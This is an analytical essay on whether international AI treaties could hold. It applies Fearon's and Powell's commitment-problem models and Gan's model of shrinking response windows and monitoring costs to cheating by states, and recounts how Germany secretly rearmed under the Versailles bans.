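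Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have avoided a war by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Germany could not have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into pressing Austria-Hungary anyway. Fearon does not think this problem caused the First World War by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But it did make them much more willing to risk a war.

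### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and a simplified version of Fearon's model. Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the income and security that come from permitted tools. They value each period's benefit at 0.9 times the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. If the lagging state breaches the treaty, each state loses 1, and the lagging state has a chance of winning the entire stream. That chance is *p* if it breaches now and *p*′ if it breaches in the next period or later.

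If *p* is 0.5, a breach now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to each side. Sharing the benefit equally for ever would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer that. But suppose the leader's tools for finding and sabotaging secret projects improve, and the lagging state's chance falls to 0.2. A breach is then worth only 1 to the lagging state, and the leader can cut its share to 10 per cent without provoking one. The lagging state will therefore stay in the treaty only if

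10*p* − 1 ≤ 1 + 0.9(10*p*′ − 1).

The left side is what the lagging state expects to get from a breach now. On the right, the 1 is the most the leader can give it today, all of this period's benefit. The rest is what the lagging state can still secure in the next period, discounted by a tenth.

| Chance of success next period | Value of a breach now | Most the state can get by staying | Share of this period's benefit it needs |
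|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 4.60 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 | 85% |
| 0.43 (the limit, rounded) | 4 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.90 | 310%, which is impossible |

The treaty can survive a fall from 0.5 to 0.45, but not a fall to 0.2. Even with the smaller fall, the leader has to give up 85 per cent of the benefit in the first period, compared with 40 per cent if nothing were changing. A leader that wanted to use its advantage immediately might refuse, and the treaty would then fail even though a workable bargain existed.

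How fast the lagging state declines matters more than how far. If its chance fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in five equal steps, the leader could prevent a breach at every step, but it would have to give up between 70 and 94 per cent of the benefit during the decline. The lagging state would end up as weak as after a sudden fall, but it would never have been better off breaking the treaty.

### Slow and sudden shifts in power

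In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain several causes of war that had seemed unrelated. A bargain breaks down when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the stream is worth 10 and a breach would leave each side with 4, so the surplus is 2.

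The rising state makes every offer in Fearon's model, so it keeps the whole surplus. Powell assumes only that the rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so it could credibly promise the surplus to the other side. Then the treaty in the example might survive a fall to about 0.23. Whether it survives a fall to between 0.23 and 0.43 depends on how much of the surplus the lagging state can expect later. Rules that gave a weaker member some bargaining power could therefore help keep it in the treaty.

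Powell also discusses a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that itself makes them stronger. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight. But they may fight over a mountain pass or a river crossing, where a small transfer of land causes a jump in military strength. If war would destroy a tenth of what they are dividing, Powell's formula implies that war is certain only if the jump raises the stronger side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points.

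Most of the gains that companies have reported from narrow tools are small and frequent, so they resemble gradual change more than jumps. But a new tool might suddenly make secret data centres easy to find. Signing the treaty could also cause a jump if the lagging state had to give up its general agents and reveal the location of its chips all at once. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because its government thought he would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A list of a country's data centres would help inspectors, but a hostile leader could also use it to choose targets, and the lagging state could not take the information back.

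### What the leader would have to promise

A lagging state would want the leader to promise not to exploit its better tools, to keep sharing the benefits of AI, and not to build the banned agent first.

The leader's promise not to exploit its tools would be hard to define. It could use better software to spy more effectively, plan a blockade, or drive a harder bargain in a trade dispute without necessarily breaking the treaty. The lagging state could lose a good deal without being able to point to a violation. It would have less to fear if it had nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even AGI would not allow a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike, or to defend itself perfectly against one. If so, the leader could not safely invade such a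 state with narrow tools either. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if the strike were impossible. Most lagging states have no nuclear weapons and would have more reason to worry.

In the worked example, the leader promises to share benefits. It has a reason to be generous while a breach by the lagging state might succeed, and much less reason once that chance has passed. The kind of benefit therefore matters as well as the amount, because the leader can switch off access to a model in its own data centre but cannot take back knowledge that foreign engineers have already learned.

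The promise not to be the first to build the banned agent raises a different problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because the loser may not get another turn. This weakens Abraham and colleagues' hopeful result for a repeated game, at least if losing the race to a general agent would be permanent.

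In the example, no division of the benefit would be safe if moving first rather than second raised a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A leader with stored agents and seven times as many chips might well have a strong reason to move first. However, Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders apparently believed strongly in striking first in 1914, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

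A lagging state might also defect to avoid the expense of guarding against the leader indefinitely. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A treaty that left the leader able to break out within weeks could force rivals to pay for constant surveillance and defence, and some might decide that building their own agent was cheaper.

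### Why good intentions are not enough

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. First, a penalty for breaking that promise might look severe today but seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions can change, because new people take office and the same people may want different things once they are able to dominate other countries.

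A government would also have to reassure its rivals about private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. They might give little weight to a US government promise that did not cover Google, which owns DeepMind.

Patell and Guest find that restraint is very hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. It becomes easier if rivals doubt either point or expect to catch up eventually, because reassurance then only has to convince them that an attack isn't worth the risk. A tool-only treaty should create some of that doubt, since the leader's permitted tools would probably be less decisive than the powerful AI Patell and Guest consider. But this doesn't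 make the leader's promise not to build the banned agent more credible, because breaking it could give the leader the decisive advantage its rivals fear.

### Making the promises credible

One remedy is to slow the change down. The AI Futures Project's Plan A does this partly by restricting AI-driven growth to closely monitored zones. The reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, even if the two had started level. Narrow tools would probably produce a much smaller difference. But the leader would have to hold back work that the treaty allows, and a promise to do that is also a promise about its future behaviour. Discoveries also arrive irregularly, so nobody could guarantee a smooth decline.

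A treaty could also slow a lagging state's decline by letting it keep a substantial legal stock of chips and experienced engineers. Fearon notes that a declining state would have no need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in. The chips and engineers would help the lagging state make that commitment, but they would also leave it better equipped to cheat.

Third parties could guarantee the promises only if they were able to hurt the leader. Patell and Guest point out that other states usually punish broken promises in later dealings, and that a country powerful enough to ignore those states might not care. They cite the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar rule would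 make it harder for an accused state to block action against itself. But sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries imposing them far more than sanctions on Iran did.

The leader could instead hand over something valuable in advance. European powers once practiced "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this as a way for a rising state to limit its advantage and so avoid an attack. The AI leader could give lagging states chips or knowledge, which would strengthen them whatever the leader did later.

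The leader could also put up collateral. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a deposit with a repayment date would tempt an aggressive government to wait until it was repaid and then attack.

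For its promise to be credible, the leader must face a penalty that depends on what it does later and is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Spending money to show goodwill would not work. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would pay just as readily as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. In the worked example, the leader could gain 4 by abandoning an equal split after the lagging state's chance had fallen to 0.2, so it would need to put up collateral worth four periods of the benefit. A real government might find that politically impossible, and it might also be able to take the chips back by force unless the host destroyed them first.

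Collateral works best for promises that are easy to check. A host country could reasonably seize chips after an invasion or the discovery of a banned training run, but hardly because the leader had bargained hard over trade. Simple technical limits on military tools have a similar advantage. As Patell and Guest observe, a weapon that shuts down outside a permitted area only has to detect its location, whereas one that fires only in self-defence has to identify an attack correctly despite attempts to deceive it.

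States could also make promises before they know which of them will need the other's promise. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither is sure which of them will dominate. A tool-only treaty might come too late for such an agreement on AI as a whole, because everyone would already know who was ahead. An agreement might still be possible in fields of narrow AI where it is unclear who leads.

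### Plan A as a bargain

Plan A relies on several of these remedies. For collateral, Rodriguez and Cox describe kill switches that would let each country destroy its rival's new data centres. Critics still doubt that both governments would keep to the plan.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. In general, the countries ban whatever a majority considers unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic thinks a government would want better rules before letting its greatest rival destroy its data centres.

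This objection fits the commitment problem well. If bargaining power decides each dispute, a state that expects to weaken must also expect the rules to turn against it. A fixed procedure could protect that state, which the critic thinks was the purpose of the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. But any procedure that satisfied Washington would probably displease Beijing, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote. The AI Futures Project's author replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that open research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even without one.

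In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to how Plan A would divide the benefits. Sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Powell shows that if conflict is costly, there is always some division that both states would prefer, so this objection cannot rest on the size of the benefits alone. It is more convincing when based on domestic politics, which Fearon considers a common reason governments treat an issue as indivisible. Friedman notes that an American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and private companies, and that the Chinese Communist Party might prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI under international supervision.

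Better inspection would not remove this distrust. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed ban on superintelligence, states in its preamble that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Inspectors can establish whether the leader is complying today, but a lagging state also needs to know why the leader would comply after becoming stronger. Friedman makes this criticism of the Plan A scenario, and adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, because it might lose its own data centres if it waited. He reports that the scenario's team estimated a chance of about 48 per cent that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and outside arbitration, which would limit how much either side could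 lose in a single step.

### Do declining states usually fight?

States often decline without starting a war. Britain accepted the rise of the United States around 1900, and the Soviet Union did not attack anyone to prevent its own collapse. A list of wars leaves out the times a declining state kept the peace, so the historian A. J. P. Taylor's belief that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war does not show how often decline leads to war. Fearon cites Jack Levy's view that fear of decline rarely causes a war by itself. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke goes further and argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient.

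The evidence on AI is thinner and consists of forecasts. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways a race to AGI might lead to preventive war and judged the probability low. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another from getting one. A lagging state close to building a banned agent might therefore have more reason to fear an attack from a leader that already had one than to launch an attack itself.

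A government that would never go to war over its decline might still authorise a hidden data centre, though, because a state loses much less by secretly breaking a treaty than by fighting a war. The history of wars may therefore make lagging states look more patient than they would be under a treaty. If each side in the worked example lost 0.2 from a breach instead of 1, the treaty could no longer survive a fall below about 0.40, even on Powell's more generous assumption about what the leader can promise.

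## Does the temptation to cheat grow as a treaty ages?

The commitment problem gives a lagging state a reason to break a treaty early, before the leader becomes too strong to challenge. But the danger could also grow with time. If a lagging state kept adding chips while the treaty was in force, it could build a banned agent faster in the third year than in the first, and the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

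In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the possibility that the temptation to cheat grows as a treaty ages. The paper considers a 36-month general pause in frontier AI. Unlike a tool-only treaty, the pause has a fixed end date and no provisions on narrow tools.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model, a lagging state advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains, so it is fast while there is plenty to copy and fades as the lagging state draws level. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the catch-up time is

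T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ*G* / *a*.

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to a state's own research at the moment of the halt. The more a state has relied on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch up relative to its original lag. Suppose a state has stayed six months behind the leader and gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion. It will need 12 months to catch up, closing about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six.

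These figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both numbers are judgements, and the share of progress due to diffusion is calculated from them. That share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

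Raschka's comparison of open and closed models suggests a shorter lag of about three months. If diffusion still supplied 80 per cent of China's progress, the formula would give a catch-up time of about six months.

### Why the response window shrinks

The formula assumes that a state's own research never speeds up. In Gan's full model it does, because compute doubles every six months and better AI models help with research. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

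During the pause, both states stop improving their general models, so the gap between them stays the same. But their data centres keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A ten-month deadline for inspectors to find any breach would be adequate on the first day but too long a year later, even though neither country's AI had visibly changed.

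Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more extreme version. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year before this growth might take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Companies would also know of published methods that the treaty barred them from using, and a state that broke the treaty could adopt them at once.

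The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran raised a similar worry. It was meant to extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, but only for ten years, after which some restrictions would start to lapse. Barack Obama told NPR that by years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges could have shrunk the breakout time "almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*). The State Department soon qualified the remark (The Times of Israel, *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*). The United States left the deal in 2018, before the deal reached those years. Iran's breakout time would have shrunk partly because restrictions expired, whereas in Gan's model the window shrinks even with every restriction still in force.

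### What it costs to deter a secret programme

Gan combines this shrinking window with a game in which both states pay for monitoring and then decide whether to comply. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A state that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If monitoring exposes the programme in time, the other state restarts and both get 1.0.

If monitoring would expose a secret programme at a rate of *m* findings per month, the chance of exposure within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). At the start of the pause, *w* is 12, and *m* must be at least 0.032 to deter cheating. At that rate the chance of exposure is 32 per cent. A cheating state, which gets 1.0 if exposed and 3.2 if not, can then expect a payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. For a window of any length, *m* must be at least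 0.383/*w*, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0).

Each state gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. The example sets the monitoring cost at 27 × *m* for each state. Cooperation is therefore possible only while 27 × 0.383/*w* is at most 1.5, which requires a response window *w* of at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
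|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

After month 18.9, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each state more than the state gains from it. The treaty could therefore end in an open dispute over inspections even if neither state had cheated.

If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. If it cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would last until month 31.8. By then the scheduled end of the pause would be so close that a secret programme could not catch up before the leader restarted, so Gan's game would no longer apply. For a permanent treaty, which has no scheduled restart, the same equations put the limit shortly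 after month 36.

Monitoring that deters cheating may still be poor at stopping a state that cheats anyway. In the example, such a state would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times as much as the states would be willing to pay for.

### Closer rivals

A lagging state with as much compute as the leader would be much harder to deter. If it were still six months behind but relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement could start at half the baseline cost but not at the full baseline cost.

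China is between these cases. The lagging state in Gan's main example does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support, but by Epoch AI's figures China has about a seventh of American compute. Interpolating between the paper's results for stronger rivals suggests that such a state would initially need about eight months to catch up, and that the agreement would last about four months.

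If the two states were also equal in capability, whichever cheated would be ahead immediately. An agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive. If a decisive lead equaled the first 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation would last until month 12.4. If it equaled only the first six months, cooperation could never begin.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, evenly matched states were less tempted to exploit a partner that paused. States in that model choose only once and cannot respond to a breach. A lead gives the leader more time to respond in Gan's model, but it may also leave the lagging state with less to gain from cooperating.

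### How much to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and different values change the dates greatly. The paper's simulation of a race, which draws on the AI Futures Project's estimates, gives an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Safety research during the pause would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation would then last only until month 10.4.

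The payoff of 3.2 also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the calibration, a lagging state that starts cheating on the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once the lagging state is in front, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if the state could use a temporary lead, perhaps to coerce its rival, or badly wanted even brief parity.

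Gan also assumes that the lagging state secretly runs its normal national research programme with compute that keeps doubling, which probably makes the modelled response window shrink too fast. If the state could use only the 1.5 per cent of its compute that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss, and could not add to it, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 33 months, which would fall only if methods improved. This figure assumes that a tiny project could absorb the leader's methods as quickly as a national one. The response window depends on how much compute a state can divert undetected.

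### What changes if tools stay legal

A tool-only treaty would give both states a reason to keep building data centres. These could later be used to train a general agent, so the response window would shrink roughly as Gan describes unless the treaty limited compute or inspectors could see what the chips were doing. A low cap on individual training runs would not stop the window from shrinking, because a state that broke the treaty would ignore the cap.

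Profits from tools would strengthen a treaty only if a state would lose them by cheating. If the state would earn the same profits in a race or after a breach, they add equally to every payoff and don't change its incentive to cheat.

The balance of power in tools matters more than the growth of compute. In Gan's example, each state has half of what the paper calls strategic control, both under the treaty and in a race. Suppose the leader's better tools reduced the lagging state's share under the treaty by five percentage points a year, with everything else unchanged. By the same formulas, cooperation would end at about month 9 instead of month 18.9. If the lagging state's share started below about 43 per cent, the treaty could not begin. The five-point decline is invented, but the result suggests that a modest change in the balance could matter as much as the growth of compute.

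Work on tools could also produce methods that help train general agents. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In Gan's model, compute already grows fourfold a year. If a threefold gain in efficiency had the same effect as tripling the number of chips, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. That is close to the variation of Gan's model in which compute doubles every three months, where cooperation lasts until month 10.9.

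Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks any treaty meant to last more than a few months would probably need research limits like those in MIRI's draft. The restricted research would be hard to separate from ordinary work on tools. Inspectors would also need to check that a permitted training run was for a narrow purpose.

The treaty could instead tighten its limits as methods improve. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would monitor medium-sized training runs and test the resulting models, and could lower the compute thresholds if smaller runs became dangerous. *AI breakout time*, a proposal published online before the September 2026 summit, would set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded team should need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The margin is large because the estimate could easily be wrong, and governments would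 still have a chance to act if the true time were one year. If someone leaked a better method, the treaty's overseers could lower the permitted level and order the destruction of the strongest legal models.

But Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A lagging state might destroy its own models while suspecting that the leader had kept copies.

A limit on chips would be easier to check. Forethought suggests banning new compute and chip factories at first, while AI improves slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the response window stops shrinking if compute stops growing. But better software is more likely to leak to covert projects, and a ban on new chips would hold back the tool industry that a tool-only treaty is supposed to protect.

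### Whether a state would cheat early or late

Fearon's declining state acts early because its chance of winning is about to fall, whereas the lagging state in Gan's model can wait because its chance of success is rising. If monitoring stayed at its initial level, a secret programme would have a 68 per cent chance of success at the start of the pause, 76 per cent after one year and 83 per cent after two. A state that expected this could enjoy the treaty's benefits, expand its data centres and decide later whether to cheat.

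The timing depends on whether monitoring improves faster than the response window shrinks. To keep the chance of cheating successfully at 68 per cent, the rate of detection would have to rise by 39 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent in the second. If it rose faster, the lagging state would have a better chance now than later, and the commitment problem would give it a reason to cheat early. That could happen if the leader's permitted tools became very good at finding hidden data centres, or if a limit on new chips left covert projects with ageing hardware. The lagging state would have this reason only if it also expected worse treatment once its chance had passed, so a treaty that could guarantee it an acceptable share of the benefits would remove the reason to cheat early.

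Cheating becomes more attractive as a treaty ages if legal compute accumulates and useful methods spread while inspection barely improves. The leader's growing advantage in tools would add to the temptation. Gan's model does not consider that the lagging state could meanwhile use its increasingly credible threat of breakout to demand better terms.

The leader would then face a commitment problem, since its ability to respond would be declining and it could not rely on the lagging state to stay moderate. It might abandon the treaty early or attack suspected sites while it still had time. Under Plan A, China's compute would grow from a tenth of the American total to more than half by 2040, according to figures Forethought uses. An American government might see that as a reason to leave, even if China had complied throughout.

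Fear of an accident could discourage a late breach. Forethought expects a faster burst of AI progress to be more dangerous. If the lagging state thought advancing alone carried a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, rather than the 20 per cent in Gan's example, its payoff from successful cheating would fall from 3.2 to 2.7. Cooperation would then need a response window of only 2.25 months.

Faster progress may not be more dangerous, though. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that restarts with more compute spends less time at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of cumulative risk during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. According to the paper, catching up quickly could still add risk if danger grew more than proportionally with speed. A government that believed its engineers could manage a fast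 restart safely would have less reason to avoid one.

The temptation to cheat could also peak twice. In the first months, inspectors would still be counting chips, and a state that planned to hide some would know it had little time left to do so. Cheating would be harder once inspections were working well, but growing data centres and better methods could make it attractive again in later years.

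## How did Germany rearm under the Versailles weapons bans?

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having classes of weapons that its neighbours kept. Germany secretly evaded the bans for more than a decade, then openly abandoned them in 1935. Dodge and Hochberg cite this history as a warning about AI treaties. The evidence is better than for most cases of cheating because the Allies captured many German documents in 1945.

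### The terms and the inspectors

The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. All had to be volunteers, and ordinary soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so the army could not build a large reserve by training men briefly. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919) shows that Germany also had to dissolve its General Staff, which planned its wars, and could not make or import tanks, armoured cars or poison gas. Article 198, which the French Senate reproduces, banned military and naval air forces. The navy could keep 15,000 men and a few old ships, but no submarines.

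German negotiators had offered to accept the main ideas behind these terms if Germany could join the League of Nations immediately as an equal and other states gave up conscription within two years. The Allies refused and insisted that Germany disarm first and unconditionally, though they called German disarmament one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction of arms, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*.

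Allied commissions for the army, navy and air force checked that Germany complied. On paper, they could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. But the army commission had only 337 officers and about 700 other staff, which Burns and Urquidi (1968) judged too few for the work in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency. Its inspectors also struggled to define a weapon, because much the same machinery made sporting and military rifles, and the same nitrogen compounds went into fertiliser and gunpowder.

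By 1923 the inspectors had destroyed more war material than Germany had owned in 1914, and by 1924 they had visited nearly 7,000 factories. But when they found a violation, they could only report it to the Allied governments and wait.

The last commission left Germany on 31 January 1927. Its final report said that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". That week, however, The Spectator (1927) reported that Germany had formally met its obligations. Time's *International Momentous Transition* said that Marshal Foch, the French commander who certified this, knew better than anyone that it was untrue. The Allies had decided that Germany was weak enough for France to be safe.

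### Schools, factories and front companies

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to work with Soviet Russia. Both countries were hostile to the peace settlement and wanted to be rid of Poland, which now had land that Germany had lost. They restored diplomatic relations in the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922 and negotiated military cooperation in secret. The historian Ian Johnson describes the partnership in *Sowing the Wind* (War on the Rocks), drawing on Russian, German and other archives.

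Seeckt first hoped that German companies would make banned weapons in Russia and one day supply a larger German army from there. Most of these ventures failed. The biggest, a Junkers aircraft factory near Moscow, lost so much money that the company's owner leaked the story to members of the German parliament. The Manchester Guardian published it on 3 December 1926, and the German government fell after losing a confidence vote. On 11 December, the Allies announced that they would withdraw their inspectors.

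The two armies then concentrated on training and testing, which cost much less than factories. German pilots had trained at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, since 1924. According to Burns and Urquidi, the school trained about 120 fighter pilots by 1933 and nearly 100 observers by 1930. Johnson counts almost 1,000 Germans who lived there at some point, including mechanics and engineers. All seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes to Lipetsk. The school cost about 2 million of the nearly 10 million marks the German army budgeted for flying after 1925.

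Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs at a tank school in Kazan, code-named Kama, where German and Soviet officers trained together. Those designs led to the Panzer I to IV, which made up most of Germany's tank production in the Second World War.

Germany had less success with chemical weapons. A joint gas factory near Samara closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were withholding information. In Germany, the chemical company I.G. Farben refused to help the army. From 1926 the two countries tested gases and ways of spreading them at Tomka, also near Samara. German commanders concluded from these tests that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

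The navy worked mainly through companies in other countries. In 1922, a design firm called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw opened in The Hague with Krupp's submarine designers and money from the German navy. A 750-ton boat built in Cadiz became the model for the submarines U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland became the model for U-1 to U-24.

Captain Walter Lohmann handled part of the navy's secret money and put some of it into ordinary businesses, including the film company Phoebus. When Phoebus failed in 1927, a journalist traced its funding to the navy, and the scandal led to the defence minister's resignation in January 1928. Secret rearmament continued under closer cabinet supervision. As with the Junkers leak, German politicians lost their jobs, but the exposure did not make the Allies act.

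Some of this work may have been legal. The treaty banned making tanks in Germany or importing them, but did not clearly stop a private German firm from building them in another country. Burns and Urquidi think such work was probably allowed even when the German armed forces paid for it. The treaty did forbid military missions abroad, so the joint schools were harder to defend legally.

### Work the treaty did not forbid

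Civil aviation gave the armed forces a legal way to preserve their knowledge of flying. Former wartime pilots formed a flying club in 1920, and a company backed by the defence ministry later set up ten flying schools where officers could keep up their skills. Lufthansa, the national airline, tested aircraft and built a worldwide communications network, and the armed forces followed both closely.

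The treaty did not mention rockets, which no army then used as long-range weapons. German army engineers began studying them around 1930 and hired the young Wernher von Braun in 1932. This research produced the V-2 missile, but only during the Second World War, long after Germany had abandoned the treaty.

Germany designed the *Deutschland* class of warships to make the most of a tonnage limit. It could replace its old battleships with ships of up to 10,000 tons, which the Allies expected to be fairly weak. The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* explains that German designers saved weight, partly by welding the hull, and used the savings for more guns and armour. The finished ships still weighed somewhat more than 10,000 tons. The first, launched in 1931, had six 11-inch guns, while a separate naval treaty limited British, French and American cruisers to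 8-inch guns. But the *Deutschland* ships were slower than those cruisers, and Germany built only three.

The small army could choose its recruits carefully and keep them for twelve years, and Seeckt trained them as the core of a much larger force. Burns and Urquidi conclude that before 1933 Germany gained far more military strength from these legal methods than from secret ones.

### Secret preparation and open rearmament

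In February 1927, General Heye told the German cabinet that the army had hidden about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery guns, but he thought the ammunition would last for only one day of battle. In March 1933, the army still had only enough ammunition for 14 days of fighting against Poland. For most of the period, its mobilisation plans called for 21 divisions, but its weapons office thought this unrealistic and prepared for 16.

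Hitler did not rearm at full speed immediately after taking power in January 1933. Late that year he decided to triple the army to 300,000 men, which took about 18 months because equipment was short. He also had reason to be careful, because a flagrant breach might have led France to occupy the Saar, a coal-mining region under League control that would vote in January 1935 on whether to rejoin Germany.

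Germany regained the Saar on 1 March 1935. On 9 March Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men. The League condemned Germany in April but did nothing to reverse the decision. In June, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent as large as the British Commonwealth's and a submarine force 45 per cent as large. Germany commissioned the submarine U-1 eleven days later.

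The table uses figures from Burns and Urquidi to compare the end of the secret period with what followed.

| | Secret period | Under Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 100,000 men in 1931–32 | About 240,000 in late 1934; 550,000 planned in March 1935 |
| Tanks | 10 in use in 1931 | 105 from Krupp alone in 1933–34 |
| Military aircraft | 70 in 1931 | 425 aircraft of all kinds built each month in 1936 |
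| Submarines | None; prototypes built abroad | First ones in 1935 |

At the 1936 rate, German factories could have built the 70 aircraft of 1931 in about five days, and the 221 in a British estimate for 1932 in about two weeks. Almost all the weapons Germany used in 1939 therefore came from the years when it was rearming quickly and increasingly in the open.

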